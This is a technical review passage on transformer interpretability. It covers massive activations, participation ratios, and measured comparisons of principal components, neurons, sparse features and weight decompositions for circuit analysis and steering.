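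This result is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment in that model. But kurtosis can't detect an unusually large direction that is spread over many coordinates. Adam could therefore explain why large values sit on single coordinates without explaining why the network produces them.

Other research suggests that the large values have a function. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when it has nothing useful to attend to, it often puts most of its attention on the first token, called an attention sink. Massive activations usually appear on these tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models developed massive activations inside this channel too, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them larger.

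Training settings also affect the size of the outliers. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), higher learning rates increased the ratio of the largest value to the median under every optimiser tested. The ratio was lowest for Muon, an alternative to Adam. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training uses Muon to prevent extreme coordinates in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the method also changes the architecture, so Muon may not account for the whole effect.

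### How a few coordinates come to dominate

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed the large coordinates through training. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three, so the architecture doesn't determine which coordinates become large. In the run they followed closely, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the squared length of the sink token's activation grew from 55% to 99%.

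The Adam optimizer helps to keep these coordinates large. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would erode them if the gradient didn't offset it. The raw gradient's push against this decay was about a hundred times too weak, but after Adam's rescaling it was strong enough for the large coordinates. For randomly chosen coordinates, the rescaled push stayed near zero. This doesn't explain why some large coordinates persist and others collapse, since the push was similar for both.

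Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one coordinate of the input to a particular MLP layer controls whether massive activations appear. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the layer's output approaches a mix of a few columns of its output matrix, and these columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

Massive activations can dominate PCA even when they are rare. Suppose ordinary activations have length 1 and point in varied directions, while one token in 100 has an activation of length 50 that always points the same way. The variance along that fixed direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75, and the rest of the variance totals about 1, so the first component explains about 96% of the total variance. If three coordinates hold 99% of the squared length of these massive activations, as in Pythia-410m,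 the first component consists almost entirely of those three neurons.

We can count the neurons in a component by applying the formula for effective dimension to its squared weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

The participation ratio estimates how many neurons a component is spread over. For a unit-length component, it is one divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. The ratio is 1 for a component that is a single neuron, 3 for one that mixes three neurons equally, and about 1,365 for a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream. This check is still needed when a component explains much of the variance, because a dominant direction can be spread over any number of neurons.

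The dominant component appears mostly in the middle layers. Delisle and Tan found that the first component in Pythia-160M explained 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 93% after layer 3, 45% after layer 10 and 6% after the final rescaling step. In untrained copies, it explained about 4–5% throughout. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that one or a few early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them forward, and late blocks add nearly equal values with the opposite sign.

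The choice of model and tokens also matters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 models, but that models without such large values needed hundreds. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate accounted for only about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. An analyst therefore can't assume either way whether a transformer's first component is a neuron.

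Even when a few neurons make up the component, the whole group may be a better target for ablation than any one of them. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, ablating each of the three main coordinates alone reduced attention to the sink token by 0.004 to 0.015, while ablating all three together reduced it by 0.08.

Later layers also give these coordinates less weight than their size would suggest. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found five to ten massive coordinates in each of four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. In the layer where attention's value matrix weighted them least, their squared weights were typically 28–43% of an average coordinate's. The modules still wrote to these coordinates at least as strongly as to others, which helps explain why the values stay large from layer to layer.

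## Measured comparisons of principal components, neurons and sparse features

An experimenter who wants to ablate or patch a few units must first choose a kind of unit. The options include neurons and directions from PCA or a sparse autoencoder, either of which concept ablation fine-tuning can use. Researchers have compared the options by counting how many units a behaviour depends on and by testing how easily people can recognise what a unit responds to. Most studies compare only two kinds of unit, and which does better often depends on how the researchers rank and count units.

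### Components and neurons in AlexNet

The strongest evidence for principal components comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) recorded its activations on ImageNet photographs and ranked both components and neurons by variance. In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 components explain 80% of the variance, while it takes the top 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons to explain as much.

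PCA finds the orthogonal directions that capture the most variance, and neurons are also orthogonal directions, so they could at best match PCA in this comparison. The size of the gap still shows that AlexNet's neurons are strongly correlated and that no small group of them accounts for most of the variance.

Dey and colleagues then ablated more and more units, starting with those of highest variance, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing the top components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. This result was not guaranteed, because a unit with higher variance can have less effect on the output. In the two-neuron example, ablating the component with 80% of the variance changes no output, while mean-ablating the first neuron, which has 50%, reverses the sign of two of the four outputs.

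The ablations are therefore evidence that AlexNet's later layers use its high-variance directions. But the comparison favours the components, because removing 42 components removes far more variance than removing 42 neurons. It would be fairer to remove equal amounts of variance, or to rank the neurons by their effect on the output.

To test how readable components and neurons are, Dey and colleagues chose evenly spread points along each one and found the image patches with the closest activations. They showed 22 participants the patches in the right order and in a shuffled order, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. The test measures whether people can see a gradual change, which is easier than saying what a component or neuron represents. The top components also cover a wider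 range of activations than most neurons, so participants may have done better with them because the patches at the two ends looked more different.

### Sparse features and principal components

Two years earlier, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had compared components with sparse autoencoders without ranking anything by variance. Their autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c$, and then back into an approximation of $x$:

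$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j c_j f_j$$

The rows of $M$ are the learned directions $f_j$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_j c_j$, where the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. The directions don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than neurons.

They tested both methods on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M. They ran the model on a base sentence and on a target sentence with one name changed, such as "Vanessa" for "Bob", and patched a set of features $F$ from the target into the base at every token:

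$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

Here $\bar{c}_j$ is the feature's strength on the target sentence. Scores on principal components were patched in the same way. For both methods, a search over 50 examples ranked the features or components by how much patching each one reduced the KL divergence between the output and the target sentence's output.

In the residual stream at layer 11, it took fewer sparse features than principal components to get equally close to the target output, and the total change to the activation was smaller. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity term did not have this advantage, so a large set of directions to choose from is not enough to produce it.

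Principal components do better than sparse features if the goal is to match the target output exactly. Together they span the whole residual stream, so patching all of them reproduces the target activation and reduces the KL divergence to zero. Patching every sparse feature still leaves the part of the base sentence's activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Cunningham and colleagues found that autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately and could not get as close to the target output.

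The researchers also compared how easy the units are to describe. A language model wrote a description of the text that activates a unit, then used it to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. In the early layers, sparse features scored far higher, averaged over 150 units of each kind, than principal components, ICA directions, random directions or neurons. The advantage shrank with depth: ICA did about as well in layer 4, and in the final layer sparse features were hardly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that descriptions based on the input may suit late features badly, because a late feature's effect on the output often explains it better.

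### What people recognise in images

In a much larger human study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with a different kind of learned dictionary. They recruited 481 people and used the responses of the 392 who passed their checks. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new ones. Participants had to pick the new image that matched the strongly activating set, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

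The researchers built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, which recovered none of the known properties in the 2020 filter test. For each of 80 neurons per network, they fitted ten directions to the layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They then used the direction that was most often the strongest on those images.

| Network and contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
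|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matching subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matching subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants in the first experiment could sometimes answer without recognising the pattern. For example, if the contrasting images all show monkeys, the new image without a monkey is probably the right one. The researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories for the other two experiments. The dictionary's advantage nearly doubled in ResNet50, although the researchers think this control worked only partly.

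The dictionary directions were more readable than neurons, and this wasn't because the networks relied on them less. Colin and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each unit affects the network's decision. They found no significant difference between neurons and dictionary directions in ResNet50, and a slightly larger effect for dictionary directions in VGG16.

ResNet50 looked easier to understand than VGG16 when the units were dictionary directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly when the units were neurons. ResNet50's dictionary directions are spread over more neurons than VGG16's, so studying its neurons one at a time probably makes it look less interpretable than it is.

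Selection may account for part of the dictionaries' advantage. Each direction represents the most common pattern among one neuron's top images, so it is likely to be more coherent than the full set of images. Participants still did fairly well with neurons. The study did not include principal components, and its scores can't be compared with those from AlexNet because participants there had a different task.

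### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Neurons in language models do much better when researchers use the hidden layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron. This switch made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

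Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They found the circuit as follows:

1. Pair each sentence $x$ with a version $x'$ that has the other grammatical number, such as "The parent".
2. Estimate how much each neuron $h_i$ contributes to the logit difference $m$ between the two verb forms:

$$\text{score}_i = \big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

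3. Average the scores over 300 pairs and keep the neurons with the highest ones.
4. Mean-ablate all other MLP neurons and measure the logit difference on 40 new pairs.

Step 2 used a method called RelP to get more reliable gradients. RelP holds quantities such as attention weights fixed at their current values. With an older method, circuits built from neurons had to be somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, the two were about the same size, even though the autoencoders' whole reconstruction error could be counted as one unit.

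About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units. The attention layers still ran in full, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the neurons in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most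 of a set of 50 such questions.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders but not with principal components, so we don't know how many principal components of the hidden layer would match 200 neurons. Because components mix neurons, a behaviour that depends on a few separate neurons could need many components. But if those neurons usually vary together, a few components might be enough.

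### Circuits that look right because errors cancel

A small circuit can also reproduce a behaviour by accident. Suppose the logit difference is 0 when four neurons, A, B, C and D, are at their mean values, and their actual values add 3, 2, −2 and −1 to it.

| Neurons left running | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All four | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| A, C and D | 0 |
| B, C and D | −1 |
| A and B | 5 |

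A circuit containing only B has perfect faithfulness because the contributions of the three ablated neurons happen to cancel. It also passes the reverse test, since ablating B alone has the same effect as ablating everything. Yet the circuit leaves out A, which contributes more than B, and C, which contributes as much in the opposite direction.

Averaging can also hide errors. The faithfulness score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the intact model's. If the intact model's logit difference is 2 on each of two inputs, and the circuit's is 4 on one and 0 on the other, the score is still 100%.

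Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated effect, so their method would choose A before B. This makes a purely accidental match less likely, but they still ablate all the remaining neurons together, so some of the effects may cancel out. Their results from rescaling single neurons don't have this problem. The risk is greater when researchers prune a model to whichever units still let it perform a task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prunes this way, setting removed units to their means, though it first trains the models to have few connections.

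A stricter test uses an optimiser to choose which of the discarded units to ablate and which to leave running, to do as much damage as possible. If the circuit contains everything that matters, no choice should change the output much. In the example, the optimiser could switch C and D back on, which would lower the logit difference to −1, and the circuit containing only B would fail the test.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

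Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this adversarial test into the way they find their units. They split every weight matrix, apart from those that connect the model to its vocabulary, into a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each of these pieces can read along one direction, $v_c$, and write along another, $u_c$, unlike a PCP replacement. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

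A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top$$

A piece with $g_c = 1$ must stay as it is, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength from nothing to full. The training objective is to keep the output close to the original model's, both at random strengths and at strengths that an optimiser has picked to do the most harm. Training also pushes the $g_c$ towards zero, so that the model needs as few pieces as possible. In the example with four neurons, varying the strengths in this way would prevent the method from marking A, C and D as unnecessary just because they cancel when removed together.

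On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method used 9,972 pieces in total and about 205 at a typical token. The table gives the model's loss on new text.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Unnecessary pieces removed | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the necessary pieces alone leave out much of what it learned later.

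The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial ablation. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find the most harmful factors, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 25 with 160, at which point the output was nothing like the original. Braun and colleagues do not think that complete robustness is desirable. An optimiser with enough steps could probably combine thousands of tiny errors into a large one, even if the decomposition were correct. It is therefore hard to say how many steps a fair test should allow.

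One study compared the pieces found by its method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, the pieces raised the loss less under all three ways of counting units. But the pieces had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When both were trained for the same goal, the clear advantage disappeared, although the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training goal.

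The number of pieces their method uses seems more stable than the number of features transcoders use, which keeps growing with dictionary size because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. Increasing the number of available pieces eightfold, from half the original number to four times the original, hardly changed how many the method used. This makes the count of 9,972 less arbitrary than the size of a dictionary, though it comes from a model over 100 times smaller than the one in which Arora and colleagues found their neuron circuits.

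### Choosing neurons first and components second

Neurons and principal components can also be used together. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked out neurons related to a behaviour, then ran PCA on those neurons alone. They studied 23 Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models for sycophancy and for repetition, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text.

The neurons were chosen by training a linear classifier to recognise the behaviour, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and keeping the neurons with positive weights. This left an average of 37 neurons for repetition and 66 for sycophancy. On average, it took 17 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in the repetition neurons and 9 for the sycophancy neurons.

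Even among neurons selected for their link to the behaviour, the first principal component can point in an unrelated direction. For sycophancy, it explained 47% of the variance on average, but its cosine similarity with the classifier's direction averaged 0.06. Two random directions in a space of 66 neurons would average about 0.10, ignoring the sign. When the researchers described each neuron by its contribution to the layer's output instead of its activation, the similarity rose to 0.46.

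To test whether the repetition neurons affect behaviour, they scaled the neurons directly and also steered along the components:

$$\text{scaling: } \; a_i \leftarrow (1+\alpha)\,a_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } \; x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, UU^\top(x - \mu)$$

Here $x$ lists the activations of the selected neurons, μ is their mean, and the columns of $U$ are the components. As α rose from −2 to 2, repetition increased in all 23 models with both methods.

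| Intervention | Average rise in repetition rate | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling neurons | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Steering along components | 0.119 | 0.102 |

The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where steering along the components raised the repetition rate from 0.32 to 0.84. In most models, perplexity changed little with either method, so the added repetition doesn't look like a general breakdown.

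Wang and colleagues warn that the two methods can differ in strength at the same α, so the table does not show that components control repetition better than neurons. At α = −1, scaling is zero ablation and steering is mean ablation. If a neuron has a mean of 2 and a current value of 3, scaling with α = 1 raises it to 6, while steering with the same α raises it to 4 if the components capture all of its variation.

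Steering along principal components may be very similar to scaling the neurons directly. If the components explain 90% of the variance in the selected neurons, steering along them changes nearly everything that varies in those neurons, so it amounts to scaling each neuron's distance from its mean. The scaling experiment also chose neurons by their contribution to the output, while the steering experiment chose them by their activation. A better comparison would use the same neurons for both methods, scale them around their means, and match the size of the change, so that any remaining difference would be due to the components.

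One clear advantage of components is that they make models easier to compare. Neuron 500 in a Llama model has no counterpart in a Qwen model, but both models have component scores for the same examples. In canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the average correlation between two models' sycophancy scores was 0.52, compared with 0.22 when the analysis started from random neurons.

Wang and colleagues measured how much these components change when Llama-3.1-8B is trained further. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, the subspaces had an average overlap of 0.75 with the originals. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the overlap was 0.94. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite how a model represents a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how it uses the existing representation.

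However, DPO also changed the behaviour much less. Models fine-tuned to be more or less sycophantic scored 0.65 and 0.33 for sycophancy, while the two DPO models scored 0.47 and 0.44. A smaller change in behaviour would probably leave the subspace more intact under any method. Separating these explanations would require comparing fine-tuning and DPO at points where they have changed the behaviour by the same amount.
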